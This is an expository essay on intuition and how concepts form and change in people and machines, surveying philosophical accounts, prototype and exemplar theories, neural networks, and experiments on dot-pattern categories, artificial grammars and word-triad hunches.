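# Intuition and how it forms and revises concepts, in people and machines

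## What intuition, concepts and understanding mean

Intuition is judgement that comes without the reasoning that would support it. For example, a woman answers the telephone, hears one "hello" and knows that the caller is her brother and that something has upset him. If asked how she knows, she might say only that he sounded flat or a bit slow. She learned his voice by hearing it for years, without trying to, and could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick him out. Psychologists and philosophers have treated such judgements as a source of concepts, as evidence about concepts and as a cause of error. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have found something similar in programs that learn from examples and give good answers that nobody can trace to a rule.

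In *Rational Intuition*, a collection of essays by philosophers and psychologists, Osbeck and Held found that scholars use "intuition" for a process, the product of that process, a foundation of knowledge and a method of getting knowledge. They also cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who wrote in 1962 that people had seriously proposed expelling the word from the dictionary. In his encyclopedia entry *Intuition* (1967), Richard Rorty wrote that intuition in the broadest sense is "immediate apprehension", and that "immediate" has as many senses as there are things that might stand between a knower and what he knows. Writers on intuition disagree largely because they differ over which of these things must be absent.

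### Senses of "intuition"

In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of the 1620s, René Descartes excluded inference from intuition. By intuition he meant a conception that an attentive mind forms so easily and distinctly that no room for doubt remains. Anyone can intuit that he exists, that he thinks, and that a triangle has just three sides. Arguments also depend on intuition. To conclude that 2 and 2 come to the same as 3 and 1, a person must see that 2 and 2 make 4, that 3 and 1 make 4, and that the conclusion follows from the two. A long deduction has many such steps, and because nobody can hold them all in view at once, its certainty rests partly on memory. Descartes's remedy was to run through the steps repeatedly. Someone who has learned how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E should practice the series until he passes from A to E so fast that he seems to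 see the whole at once. On this view, reasoning can become intuition, but of a clear sort, because the thinker could still slow down and point to every link.

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant distinguished intuitions from concepts. His term *Anschauung*, which English translators render as "intuition", covers much of what we would now call perception. An intuition refers directly to one particular thing, such as this bird on this branch. A concept refers to a thing indirectly, through a mark that many things can share. We receive objects through the senses and think about them through the understanding, and knowledge needs both. "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind," Kant wrote. He also held that some intuition comes before all experience. If we take the idea of a physical body and set aside what the intellect contributes (substance, force) and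 what sensation contributes (hardness, colour), shape and extension remain. He called these pure intuition. He thought geometry depended on it, because analysing the concepts "line" and "triangle" could not show that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Kant's readers still disagree about how far an intuition can present anything without concepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kantian Conceptualism/Nonconceptualism* (2020).

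In *An Introduction to Metaphysics*, the French philosopher Henri Bergson (1903) rejected symbols and ready-made concepts. He distinguished moving round a thing from entering into it. Photographs of a town from every possible angle never add up to the town one walks about in, and translations of a poem into every language never give the poem. Analysis similarly breaks an object into elements it shares with others, so it always leaves out what is unique and can go on for ever without finishing. Intuition is the "intellectual sympathy" by which one places oneself inside the thing. Bergson's best example was a person's own self as it passes through time, the one reality he thought everybody grasps from within. He still wanted concepts, but supple, almost fluid ones that could be moulded to what intuition found.

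If intuition grasps something inexpressible, as Bergson held, people cannot use their intuitions to correct one another's. Nosal (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Intuition, Consciousness and Cognition*, reads Bergson as somewhat pessimistic about knowledge and Descartes as optimistic. Bergson's fame also did some harm to the subject's reputation among scientists. Osbeck and Held quote a 1917 paper by John Laird, who described Bergson's followers as believing that intuition lay beyond the scope of scientific psychology. Experimental psychologists published very little on intuition before the late 1940s.

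Many philosophers today use "intuition" for a state in which a proposition seems true to someone who considers it. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) include the claims that a square cannot have five sides and that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what sort of state this is. Paradoxes make it hard to accept David Lewis's view that intuitions are simply opinions, because a principle can still seem true to people who reject it. For example, logicians reject the principle that for any condition you can state there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, because it leads to a contradiction (as with the set of all sets that do not contain themselves). The principle still seems true to them. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length, one ending in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails, still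 look unequal to someone who has just measured them.

Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies to believe, which incline us towards a proposition without making us believe it. But a logician driving home in heavy traffic still tends to believe the principle about sets, though she is having no intuition about it at the time. George Bealer concluded that an intuition is a conscious episode of its own kind. He observed that when people first meet the logical law that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "either not A or not B", it often seems neither true nor false, and after a moment it seems true. Timothy Williamson looked for such an episode in his own mind and found only an inclination to believe. Since each man is reporting on his own mind, it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

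Kirk Ludwig takes an intuition to be a belief that someone forms solely through competence with the concepts it involves. If he is right, a person's intuitions are evidence about her concepts, and philosophers can study concepts by asking what people would call a case of knowledge or of wrongdoing. But nobody can tell by introspection where a belief came from. A reaction that seems to come from competence with a concept may come partly from habit or from the wording of the question.

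In psychology, intuition usually means judgement without awareness of any reasoning. The clinical studies that Lanzirotti reviews in *Diagnosing intuition* (2025) describe it this way, and most add that it is fast and effortless. This usage goes back to some of the earliest experiments, in which "intuitive" described quick sorting by people who could not give their reasons. In 1928 De Sanctis predicted that children would beat ordinary adults at rapid estimates of size and number, because he regarded intuition as a primitive function. Osbeck and Held explain that some of his groups had only one or two members, so the results don't show whether he was right. His assumption reverses the view of Descartes, who thought the intuiting mind sees everything that bears on the matter, while the people psychologists study are aware of the answer and very little else. Arthur Reber, who studied how people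 pick up regularities without trying, wrote in 1989 that few mental processes are so obvious from the inside and so poorly understood by science.

From here on, intuition means a judgement or sense of how things are that comes without awareness of the grounds that produced it. This is the psychologist's usage with two changes. It includes a "sense" as well as a judgement, so that the logician's feeling about sets counts even though she disbelieves it. It also doesn't require speed, because a hunch may take a week to form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that definitions like this let in ordinary perception and memory, such as seeing that there is a cup on the table. That is a serious fault for a philosopher who wants to isolate intuitions about necessary truths, but it matters less here, because recognising a voice, a category or a strong chess position is close to perception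 anyway.

Later sections cover the other senses of intuition. In the Gettier cases about knowledge, philosophers use the fact that a claim seems true as evidence. The questions that occupied Descartes and Kant come up again in mathematics, where Henri Poincaré and Alan Turing both discussed intuition alongside formal proof. Bergson's fluid concepts are related to Bongard problems, modern picture puzzles whose solver must find a new concept from a dozen drawings. Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition is covered with the study of experts.

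### Four accounts of what a concept is

A concept is a mental or learned representation used to group things, draw inferences about them and recognise new instances. Gregory Murphy, quoted in a textbook chapter by Levering and Kurtz, called concepts "the glue that holds our mental world together". Someone with the concept *bird* can recognise an animal she has never seen before as a bird and expect it to lay eggs. There are four main accounts of how her mind represents the concept.

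The oldest account treats a concept as a definition. In the classical theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes it, a complex concept can be analysed into conditions that every instance must meet and that together are enough to make something an instance. Defining *bird* as "animal with feathers" works well for living animals but badly for fossils, since several dinosaurs that nobody calls birds also had feathers. The theory also makes membership all or nothing, so it doesn't explain why people regard some birds, such as robins, as better examples than others, such as penguins. Most people who can recognise a bird have never formulated a definition of one. Rorty's entry lists this ability, knowing a concept without being able to define it, among the principal meanings of "intuition".

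The prototype account replaces the definition with a single summary of the category, stored as features weighted by how often members have them. The textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation* explains this with birds. With invented weights of 1 for feathers, 1 for wings, 0.9 for flying, 0.8 for being small and 0.5 for singing, a canary has all five features and scores 4.2, while an ostrich has only feathers and wings and scores 2. The canary is therefore the better example of a bird, which agrees with what people say. The summary depends on experience, so someone who lived in Antarctica might have a penguin as her prototype, as Macmillan's *Concepts and Categories*, another textbook chapter, points out. But a bat has wings, flies and is small, so it scores 2.7 and comes out as more of a bird than the ostrich. A defender of prototypes can fix this by deducting points for fur and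 teeth, but the scores still depend heavily on which features count and by how much, and frequencies alone don't settle that.

On the exemplar account, people store remembered instances of a category rather than a summary of it. Someone might remember the robins in the garden, a neighbour's hens and an ostrich from the zoo, and she judges whether a new animal is a bird by how closely it resembles one or more of them. An emu is very different from the average bird but very similar to the ostrich, so this account easily explains how she recognises it as a bird. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, exemplar effects are prominent when people learn artificial categories in the laboratory, often of geometrical figures or cartoon creatures. Researchers debate whether either account alone could explain all the data. On both accounts people judge by overall resemblance,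 and a person can feel that something resembles a bird without being able to list the ways it does.

The fourth account, from developmental psychologists, treats a concept as a small theory. People who know why the members of a category are the way they are will use that knowledge even when appearances suggest otherwise. Frank Keil found evidence for this when he told children about an animal that was born a skunk and then came to look and behave like a cat. The children reliably answered that it was still a skunk. They seem to assume that something inside the animal makes it what it is and causes its looks. The same assumption explains why people who know that bats suckle their young, and that this goes with a particular ancestry, don't classify them as birds even though they fly.

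Most researchers no longer look for a single account of concepts and accept that prototypes, exemplars and small theories all have a place, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Definitions still have a place in mathematics and law, where people stipulate what a word covers, as with Descartes's triangle. The accounts differ in what it would take to change a concept. On the prototype account, each new bird a person sees shifts an average slightly, while on the exemplar account it adds a memory. A theory may stay the same through hundreds of new birds and then change when the person learns one fact about descent. Psychologists reserve the term conceptual change for revision of the concept itself. Someone who learns that wrens nest in her shed only adds a fact that uses the concept *bird*, but if she learns that birds are a surviving branch of the dinosaurs, she may have to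 revise the category.

### Understanding, tacit knowledge and two types of processing

Understanding is a grasp of how things are connected. A person shows it by applying what she knows to new cases, explaining them, and correcting herself when an explanation fails. (Kant uses "understanding" differently, for the mind's general power to think with concepts.) These abilities often occur together, but a person can have one without another. A student may recite why aeroplanes stay up but be unable to apply the explanation to an unfamiliar wing, and a good mechanic may repair an engine that he cannot explain.

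The mechanic has tacit knowledge, which guides what people do although they cannot put it into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, named it. The usual example is riding a bicycle. To turn right, a rider moving at a reasonable speed first steers slightly to the left, which tips the bicycle into the turn. Nearly every cyclist does this, though hardly any could describe it. Lanzirotti sets out how Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, built on such cases. Dreyfus argued that skill cannot be reduced to knowing facts, and that a learner begins with explicit rules and ends with a practised grasp of whole situations. Tacit knowledge may also come from implicit learning, in which a person picks up regularities without trying to and without being able to state them, as the woman on the telephone learned her brother's voice.

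Psychologists who study reasoning divide thinking into two types. Type 1 processing is fast and automatic. A trigger sets it off, and it makes little demand on working memory, which holds the few items we are using at the moment. Type 2 processing is slow and deliberate, and it relies on working memory. Most adults use Type 1 processing for 7 × 8. For 23 × 17 they must keep partial results in mind, and they will make more mistakes if they have to remember a telephone number at the same time. That interference is better evidence of Type 2 processing than slowness is, because many easy tasks also take a long time.

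Either type can be right or wrong, and practice can change which type a task requires. A child who is new to multiplication, for example, has to work out 7 × 8 laboriously. An intuition is a judgement that usually results from Type 1 processing, rather than the processing itself, and the person who makes it cannot tell what it is based on. Lanzirotti argues that a strict division between the types also misdescribes clinical practice, where doctors mix hunches with analysis and a gut feeling sometimes prompts a doctor to slow down and analyse.

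### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the total after a small adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Engineers start with random weights, feed in a photograph labelled "bird", measure how far the output is from that label, and run an algorithm that adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of repetitions, the middle layers turn each photograph into a list of numbers called a learned representation. Two robins give similar lists, and a robin and a lorry give very different ones. Nobody programs in feathers or beaks, and no single number in the list need stand for either. Whether the representation counts as a concept depends on whether it serves to group things,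 support inferences and pick out new instances.

A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its internal patterns come to reflect grammar, subject matter and many facts, because these help with prediction. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Many models can also do extended reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Other systems use search, exploring possible moves before choosing one. The nearest thing to intuition in a machine is an answer that comes straight from the network, without written steps or search. Using the word this way implies nothing about awareness. It is hard to establish what a language model can state about how it reached an answer, because any explanation it gives is also predicted text and may not match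 the computation behind the answer. People have a milder form of this problem, and the woman who said that her brother sounded flat may have been guessing at the reasons for her own judgment.

### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to each of the nine cases below, which range from dot patterns in the laboratory to mathematical proofs that machines found in 2026.

The experience a concept forms from limits what the concept can be. That experience may be an hour of looking at dots, twenty years of fighting fires, or most of the text on the internet. Someone who has seen only robins and sparrows has no reason to expect a bird like a penguin.

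An experimenter can ask people to state the knowledge behind an intuitive judgement, but their answers can mislead. People sometimes know more than a clumsy question brings out, and sometimes they give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with their judgement. The best tests compare what people report with what they can do, or check whether the rule they give would have produced their choices.

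An intuition might change because of more examples, a single awkward case, a teacher with a better theory, or an algorithm adjusting weights. Some intuitions stay the same despite all of these, and we then have to ask whether the concept changed while the old feeling stayed, as happened for the logician and her sets.

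## Learning a category from dot patterns and letter strings

Psychologists who study how concepts form often invent a category so that they know every example the learner has seen. They couldn't know this for a concept like *bird*, because nobody can list every bird a person saw before she had the concept. Michael Posner and Steven Keele did this in 1968 with patterns of nine dots, and experimenters have reused their method ever since.

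*The genesis and use of exemplar vs. prototype knowledge* (Robbins, Barresi and colleagues, 1978) describes a procedure for making dot patterns. The experimenter scatters nine dots at random over a grid of 30 by 30 cells to make a prototype, then makes distortions of it by moving each dot at random. In their version, a dot had a 20 per cent chance of staying put, 30 per cent of moving to one of the eight neighbouring cells, 40 per cent of landing in the ring of 16 cells beyond those, and 10 per cent of going further. Longer moves give a "high distortion", which may look nothing like the prototype at first glance.

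Posner and Keele's volunteers learned to sort distortions of several prototypes into categories without seeing the prototypes. At test they classified the prototypes very accurately, about as well as the patterns they had practised on and better than new distortions. Later studies also tested people after a delay. Hintzman (1986) summarises the usual result in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*. People do best on the practised patterns straight after training, but they lose that advantage over days or weeks, while their accuracy on the prototype falls much less.

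The volunteers may have averaged the patterns they saw and stored the average. They may also have done well on the prototype because it sits in the middle of its distortions, and so resembles the practised patterns more than most new patterns do. Posner and Keele tried to rule out the second explanation by including new distortions that were as far from the practised patterns, on average, as the prototype was. People still did better on the prototype. Robbins and colleagues objected that Posner and Keele had measured distance by adding each dot's sideways and vertical movements. By that measure, a dot that moves three cells across and four up has moved seven, but in a straight line it has moved only five. Measured in straight lines, the prototype was closer to the practised patterns than the new distortions were.

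Robbins and colleagues taught students to label distortions of two prototypes "1" or "2", then reversed the correct label for half of the patterns. Someone who remembers each pattern separately should keep giving the old labels and make errors mostly on the reversed patterns. Someone who knows only the two categories can't tell which labels were reversed and should make errors equally often on reversed and unreversed patterns. When the reversal came immediately after training, students made more errors on the reversed patterns. When it came one or three days later, they made errors equally often on both kinds, although they could still sort the patterns correctly before the reversal. They seemed to have forgotten the individual patterns and kept something more general.

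### Amnesic patients who learn a category

Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire (1993) asked whether a person could learn such a category without being able to remember the examples. They tested patients with amnesia, who could recall little from a few minutes before. Weickert, Terrazas and colleagues (2014) followed the same design and described its steps in *Perceptual Category Judgment Deficits are Related to Prefrontal Decision Making Abnormalities*. A participant looks at 40 high distortions of one prototype for five seconds each and points to the dot nearest the centre of each pattern. Nobody mentions a category until five minutes later, when the experimenter explains that all the patterns belonged to one, just as different dogs are all dogs. The participant then sees 84 test patterns and says whether each belongs to the category, without getting feedback. The prototype appears four times,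 along with 20 low distortions, 20 new high distortions and 40 random patterns.

The amnesic patients classified 59.9 per cent of the 84 patterns correctly, and healthy people did not do reliably better. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so neither group learned very much. In a recognition test, participants saw five random patterns eight times each, then saw them mixed with five new ones. Healthy people scored around 80 per cent, and the patients did significantly worse. Knowlton and Squire concluded that people can build up category knowledge from many examples without the memory system that stores the examples themselves.

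In 1995, Squire and Knowlton reported a more extreme case, a patient known as E.P., who classified 61.1 per cent of the test patterns correctly, which is normal. Yet after seeing a single pattern 40 times, he could not pick it out five minutes later. If he learned the category from the study patterns, he had a concept but no access to the experience behind it, unlike the woman who recognises her brother's "hello" and knows that she has heard him speak before.

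### A category without a stored average

The rival account says that people store only particular instances. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, the best-known version, gives it a mathematical form. For each stored instance, the model computes a similarity to the new item:

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

The constant e is about 2.718, and c sets how sharply similarity falls with distance. An exact match has a similarity of 1, and similarity shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The model adds up the similarities to all the stored instances to get a total, S. The probability of saying yes is then S/(S + k), where k represents how cautious the person is.

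Suppose that the patterns differ on only one scale, that someone has studied the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, and that c is 0.5. The average, 5, was not studied. It is 1 unit from two of the studied values and 3 units from the other two, so its total is 0.61 + 0.61 + 0.22 + 0.22, or 1.66. The table compares this total with the score from a prototype model, which stores only the average and measures similarity to it.

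| Test value | Summed similarity to 2, 4, 6 and 8 | Similarity to the average alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the average, never studied) | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| 2 (studied) | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| 3 (never studied) | 1.52 | 0.37 |
| 11 (remote, never studied) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With k set at 1, the person would accept 5 as a member 62 per cent of the time and 11 only 26 per cent of the time. The unseen average gets the highest score, although the model never calculated or stored an average. So the prototype result of 1968 cannot show that people store prototypes. But the prototype model ranks the value 3 above 2 because it is nearer the middle, while the exemplar model ranks 2 slightly higher because the person has seen it. According to Hintzman, people in real experiments classify old patterns better than new ones even after a delay, which supports at least some memory for instances.

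Hintzman's own model, MINERVA 2, also deals with forgetting. It stores each experience as a separate list of features, and a new item activates each list by the cube of its similarity to the item. Cubing gives close matches much more weight, so a list with similarity 0.8 gets an activation of 0.512, which is 64 times the 0.008 for a list with similarity 0.2. The model then adds up the activated lists, so that shared features reinforce each other and the peculiarities of any one list drop out. Forgetting deletes features at random. Performance on a practised pattern depends a good deal on that pattern's own list, so it drops as the list loses features. Performance on the prototype drops less because it depends on many lists that have lost different features. This difference had seemed to require a stored average, so the model weakens the conclusion that Robbins and colleagues drew from their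 delayed tests.

Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, argued that the same kind of model could explain amnesia if amnesic patients have the same memory system as everyone else but a lower value of c, which makes patterns blur together. Blurring harms recognition much more than categorisation, because recognition depends on one exact match, which stands out less in a blurred memory, while categorisation depends on many rough resemblances. To illustrate with invented distances, suppose that every pattern in the recognition test lies 6 units from every other. At c = 0.5, an old pattern, which matches itself exactly, scores 4.8 times as much as a new one. In the category test, suppose that members lie 5 units from each studied pattern and random patterns lie 6 units away, so that members score 1.65 times as much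 as random patterns. Halving c cuts the advantage of old patterns from 4.8 to 1.7, but that of members only from 1.65 to 1.28.

Nosofsky and Zaki also tested healthy students after a week's delay, to weaken their memory. Like the amnesic patients, the students could still categorise, at 57 per cent correct, but their recognition had dropped. This shows that a gap between the two tests is weak evidence for two memory systems, especially since the tests used different patterns, though it doesn't prove that amnesia works in the same way as a week's forgetting. E.P.'s results are harder to explain with the model. If c were so low that he could not recognise anything, every pattern would seem equally similar to every other and he would fail the category test as well.

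### Learning the category during the test

Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery noticed that E.P. might not have needed any memory of the study patterns. Of the 84 test patterns, 44 resemble one another and 40 resemble nothing in particular, so anyone who pays attention can work out from the test alone which ones belong together. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory* (Palmeri and Flanery, 1999), Flanery first took the test ten times, with new patterns each time and no study phase, and scored 81.3 per cent. She knew how the patterns were made, so the results from students who did not know were more informative.

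The students did a task in which words flashed briefly on a screen. The experimenters then told them, falsely, that dot patterns from a single category had also flashed by, too fast to see. On the recognition test the students scored at chance, since no patterns had been shown. On the category test they got 60.4 per cent right, almost exactly the score of the amnesic patients and of E.P. They accepted the prototype as a category member 70.9 per cent of the time, low distortions 61.3 per cent, high distortions 51.4 per cent and random patterns 36.6 per cent. In a follow-up with 88 students, those who had studied 40 patterns categorised no better than those who had studied none.

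Knowlton and Squire had already run an untrained control group, which scored at chance, but they had only asked those people to imagine having seen some patterns. Palmeri and Flanery suggest that the group doubted the task was possible, and point out that it tended to reject everything. An amnesic patient who is told that he has just seen 40 members of a category has more reason to try than someone asked to imagine it.

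Palmeri and Mack (2015), in *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization*, propose that people manage this by comparing each pattern with the last few in working memory, which is intact in amnesia. They also cite later experiments in which learning at test changed the results. In one such experiment, 149 students studied the usual 40 patterns. For each student's test, the experimenters picked one high distortion at random and showed it four times, along with 20 close variants. The students accepted this arbitrary pattern 71 per cent of the time and the true prototype only 58 per cent. A comparison group that took the ordinary test accepted the prototype 75 per cent of the time. The centre of the category had moved within a few minutes, without feedback, because the students kept seeing variants of a different pattern.

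People can still learn something in the study phase. Bozoki, Grossman and Smith (2006) showed invented animals to patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, whose memory for recent events is poor. Patients who had studied examples separated members from non-members better than patients who went straight to the test, and the gain from studying was about as large as in healthy people of the same age. The animals had parts that are easy to describe, such as stripes and long necks, so the result may not apply to dot patterns.

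Palmeri and Flanery suggested making the non-members distortions of a second prototype. The test then contains two clusters, and only someone who has studied the category can tell which is the right one. Paul Reber, Gitelman and colleagues used a test of this kind in *Dissociating Explicit and Implicit Category Knowledge with fMRI* (2003). Twelve healthy people pointed to the central dot in five patterns, without being told of a category, and then got 59.4 per cent right on the test. Many complained when the test began that they knew nothing and would have to guess. Another eight people, told to look for the category while studying, got 68.0 per cent right, though with so few people the gap could be chance. So healthy people do learn something from the study patterns without noticing.

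The brain scans in that experiment also differed between the groups. After incidental study, members of the category evoked less activity than non-members in a visual area at the back of the brain, as if they were easier to process. After deliberate study, members evoked more activity than non-members in several regions, including the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events. Paul Reber and colleagues took this as evidence for two kinds of category knowledge. Their evidence is limited, though, because a direct comparison of the two groups across the whole brain found no reliable difference. The contrast appeared only in regions they had picked out for closer study.

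Ease of processing might also explain why amnesic patients do badly when they must learn more than one category. With a single category, a person can accept any pattern that feels easy to process. With two, patterns from both feel easy, and the person must remember which label goes with which. Zaki and colleagues (2003) used feedback to teach patients and healthy people to sort dot patterns into categories A and B. In the later trials the patients got 55 per cent right and the healthy group 63 per cent. In Kolodny (1994), *Memory Processes in Classification Learning*, amnesic patients learned a dot category normally but were severely impaired at learning to sort paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. Defenders of a separate implicit system reply that people who know there are categories and get feedback will use deliberate memory if they have it, so such tasks are poor tests of learning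 without intention. That seems fair, but while the implicit system can mark a pattern as a familiar kind, there is not much evidence that it can tell one new kind from another.

*A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* (Sučević and Schapiro, 2023) suggests that the choice between one system and two may be too simple. It simulates the hippocampus as two pathways. One learns fast and keeps similar experiences apart, while the other usually learns ten times more slowly and lets them overlap. With the fast pathway disabled, the network entirely lost the features unique to each example, but the slow pathway still learned what members of a category share. On this account, one small brain region holds both instances and something like a prototype. That would fit the finding that damage to the hippocampus usually harms category learning only partly.

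### Letter strings and the feeling of guessing

Dot patterns are hard to describe, so it isn't surprising that people can't say what they have learned about them, but people also struggle to do this with strings of letters, which are easier to describe. In 1967 Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" for what happened when people memorised strings of letters that looked haphazard but followed rules. He made the strings with an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows with a letter on each arrow. Following the arrows from the entrance to the exit and writing down each letter produces a grammatical string. After people had memorised some strings, Reber told them that rules existed and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. In experiments like this people usually get about 60 to 70 per cent right, and few can say much about the rules.

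Reber thought his participants had learned the abstract structure of the grammar, but they might have picked up something simpler. In a toy grammar, a string is either T, some Ps and an S, or V, some Xs and an S. A person who has memorised TPS, TPPS, VXS and VXXXS can correctly accept TPPPS, because every pair of neighbouring letters in it is familiar, and reject TXXS, because she has never seen T next to X. She doesn't need to know the grammar's rules to do this. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes*, review evidence that people rely on such fragments, or on how closely a new string resembles whole strings they remember. This debate parallels the one over whether people learn prototypes or remember exemplars of dot patterns.

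Researchers can test for abstract knowledge by changing the letters and keeping the grammar, so that every T becomes an M and so on. Remembering familiar letter pairs then no longer helps. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, reports that Reber found an advantage even after such a change, though other researchers find that people usually transfer only part of what they know. Partial success is also hard to interpret. Someone who remembers TPPPS might accept MRRRF because each has a triple letter in the middle, a resemblance more abstract than shared letters but much simpler than a grammar.

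Researchers can also design sequences in which neighbouring pairs carry no information. Jenkins, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning*, used three-word nonsense sequences in which the first word determined the last and the middle word varied freely. For example, sequences that began with *bek* always ended with *jat*, with any of 24 words in between. Participants clicked on each word as they heard it, and would have clicked faster on the last word if they had learned to expect it. Across three experiments with different materials, Jenkins and colleagues found little sign of this, although earlier studies with similar tasks had found the effect. They attribute the result to the task rather than to people's capacity to learn. That may be right, but this kind of learning is evidently harder to demonstrate than the early work suggested.

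Better evidence comes from a task in which a mark jumps between four positions on a screen and people press the matching key. Researchers can arrange the order so that the next position can be predicted only from the previous two together. People get faster on the practised order and slow down when it changes. To check whether people know what they have learned, Wang and colleagues describe asking them to produce a sequence unlike the one they practised. People who know the sequence should be able to avoid it. In one study, people who had practised with no pause between marks produced as many pieces of the old sequence when trying to avoid it as when trying to reproduce it. Another team failed to replicate this, and a third then obtained both results by varying the rewards and the amount of practice.

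Augusto says the philosopher's question about an unaware knower is whether he lacks knowledge about his own knowledge. Zoltán Dienes and his colleagues tested this by asking people, after each string, whether they were guessing or had some confidence in their answer. People did better than chance even on the trials when they said they were guessing. This is good evidence of unconscious knowledge if their reports are accurate. But someone with a faint hunch may call it a guess, and a scale with more steps would catch some of those hunches.

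Dienes and Ryan Scott (2005) distinguished two kinds of knowledge that a person might be unaware of having. Structural knowledge is whatever the person has learned about how the strings are put together, whether rules, fragments or whole examples. Judgement knowledge is the knowledge that a particular string is grammatical. Dienes and Scott asked people what each answer was based on. People who named a rule or a remembered string were aware of both kinds of knowledge. People who said they were guessing, but were right more often than chance, were aware of neither. Others felt confident that a string was right but had no idea why, so they were aware only of their judgement knowledge. Their answers were intuitions, like those of native speakers, who can hear that a sentence is wrong but often can't name the rule it breaks.

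This distinction also applies to the dot patterns. Paul Reber's volunteers, who complained that they would have to guess, seem to have lacked both kinds of awareness. The distinction is also a reason to be careful with the word "unconscious". A person can be wrong about the basis of a judgement but right about how reliable it is, and only knowing its reliability matters when deciding whether to act on it.

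### Does implicit learning go with intelligence?

Arthur Reber expected implicit learning to vary little between people and to have little to do with IQ, because he believed it evolved long before deliberate reasoning. Augusto wrote in 2011 that researchers had tested these predictions insufficiently or not at all. In an early test, Reber, Walkenfeld and Hernstadt (1991) found that scores on an artificial grammar task correlated with IQ at about 0.25, while scores on a deliberate problem-solving task correlated at about 0.69. They tested only about 20 people, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.25 from zero.

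Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2010) gave a much larger group of English students, aged 16 and 17, a key-pressing sequence-learning task, along with tests of intelligence, working memory and personality. Implicit learning was more weakly related to intelligence than deliberate learning was, and it was unrelated to working memory. It was associated with two parts of intelligence, processing speed and reasoning with verbal analogies, and with marks in French and German. Students who did better at implicit learning also tended to describe themselves as more intuitive. Reber was therefore roughly right about IQ but wrong to think that differences between people in implicit learning hardly matter, since they were related to school results.

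If a test gives a person a different score each time she takes it, it cannot correlate strongly with anything, which is a problem for all such studies. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If implicit learning and IQ really correlated at 0.5, but the learning task had a reliability of 0.4 and the IQ test one of 0.9, the observed correlation would be only about 0.3. Implicit learning tasks are often unreliable, partly because everyone learns a similar, small amount. Kalra, Gabrieli and Finn (2019) had people take several of these tasks twice and found that their scores were moderately stable, which suggests a real ability that differs between people. A weak correlation between IQ and a single short task is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the two abilities are separate.

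## Sensing that three words are connected

The word *card* goes with each of the words *playing*, *credit* and *report*. Many people given only the three words feel that a linking word exists before they can say what it is, and some give up without finding it. Someone who has the feeling but not the word is like the grammar learners who felt confident about a string but had no idea why. With three words, though, the person lacks only the linking word, so an experimenter can check on every trial whether she has found it.

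In 1990, Kenneth Bowers, Glenn Regehr, Claude Balthazard and Kevin Parker built three tasks on this idea. In one, people saw two sets of three words, or triads. A fourth word linked all three words in the coherent triad, while the other triad, such as *still*, *pages* and *music*, had no common link. People tried to find the linking word, and if they failed, they had to say which triad was coherent. On the pairs they could not solve, they chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If people either sense the link or guess at random, they sensed it in about one in five of these pairs.

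In another task, people saw two fragmented drawings, one of a real object and one a meaningless arrangement of similar fragments. People who could not name the object still chose the right drawing more often than chance. In the remaining task, people saw up to fifteen clue words one at a time and wrote down a guess after each. The clues *times*, *inch*, *deal* and *peg*, for example, all go with *square*. The guesses came steadily closer in meaning to the answer before people reached it. This suggests that people approach the answer gradually, but it is not decisive, because an average over many people can rise smoothly even if each person's guesses improve suddenly at a different clue.

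The knowledge people use here comes from years of hearing and reading words together. Someone who grew up where children bring home a "school report" may never have heard the phrase "report card" and will find the first triad much harder.

### From activated memories to a hunch

Bowers and his colleagues explained their results with a two-stage model. Each clue activates the memories associated with it, and the activation spreads to related words without effort. *Playing* activates *card*, *football* and *games*, *credit* activates *card*, *bank* and *debt*, and *report* activates *card*, *school* and *news*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each clue adds 0.3 to every word it is associated with, and that a word comes to mind when its total reaches 1. After three clues, *card* has 0.9 and the other words have 0.3. The person can't name *card* yet, but it is more active than the other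 words, and she has a hunch that the clues belong together. With an incoherent triad such as *dream*, *ball* and *book*, the activation spreads to different words and fades.

Bowers and his colleagues called this the guiding stage. If a fourth clue, *birthday*, adds another 0.3, *card* passes the threshold and comes to mind. In this integrative stage, the hunch becomes a hypothesis that the person can state and check against each clue. Zander, Öllinger and Volz (2016), in *Intuition and Insight*, object that the model leaves unclear what makes a person pass from one stage to the other. The build-up in the example would explain the shift if more clues kept coming, but people sometimes find the answer minutes after the last clue.

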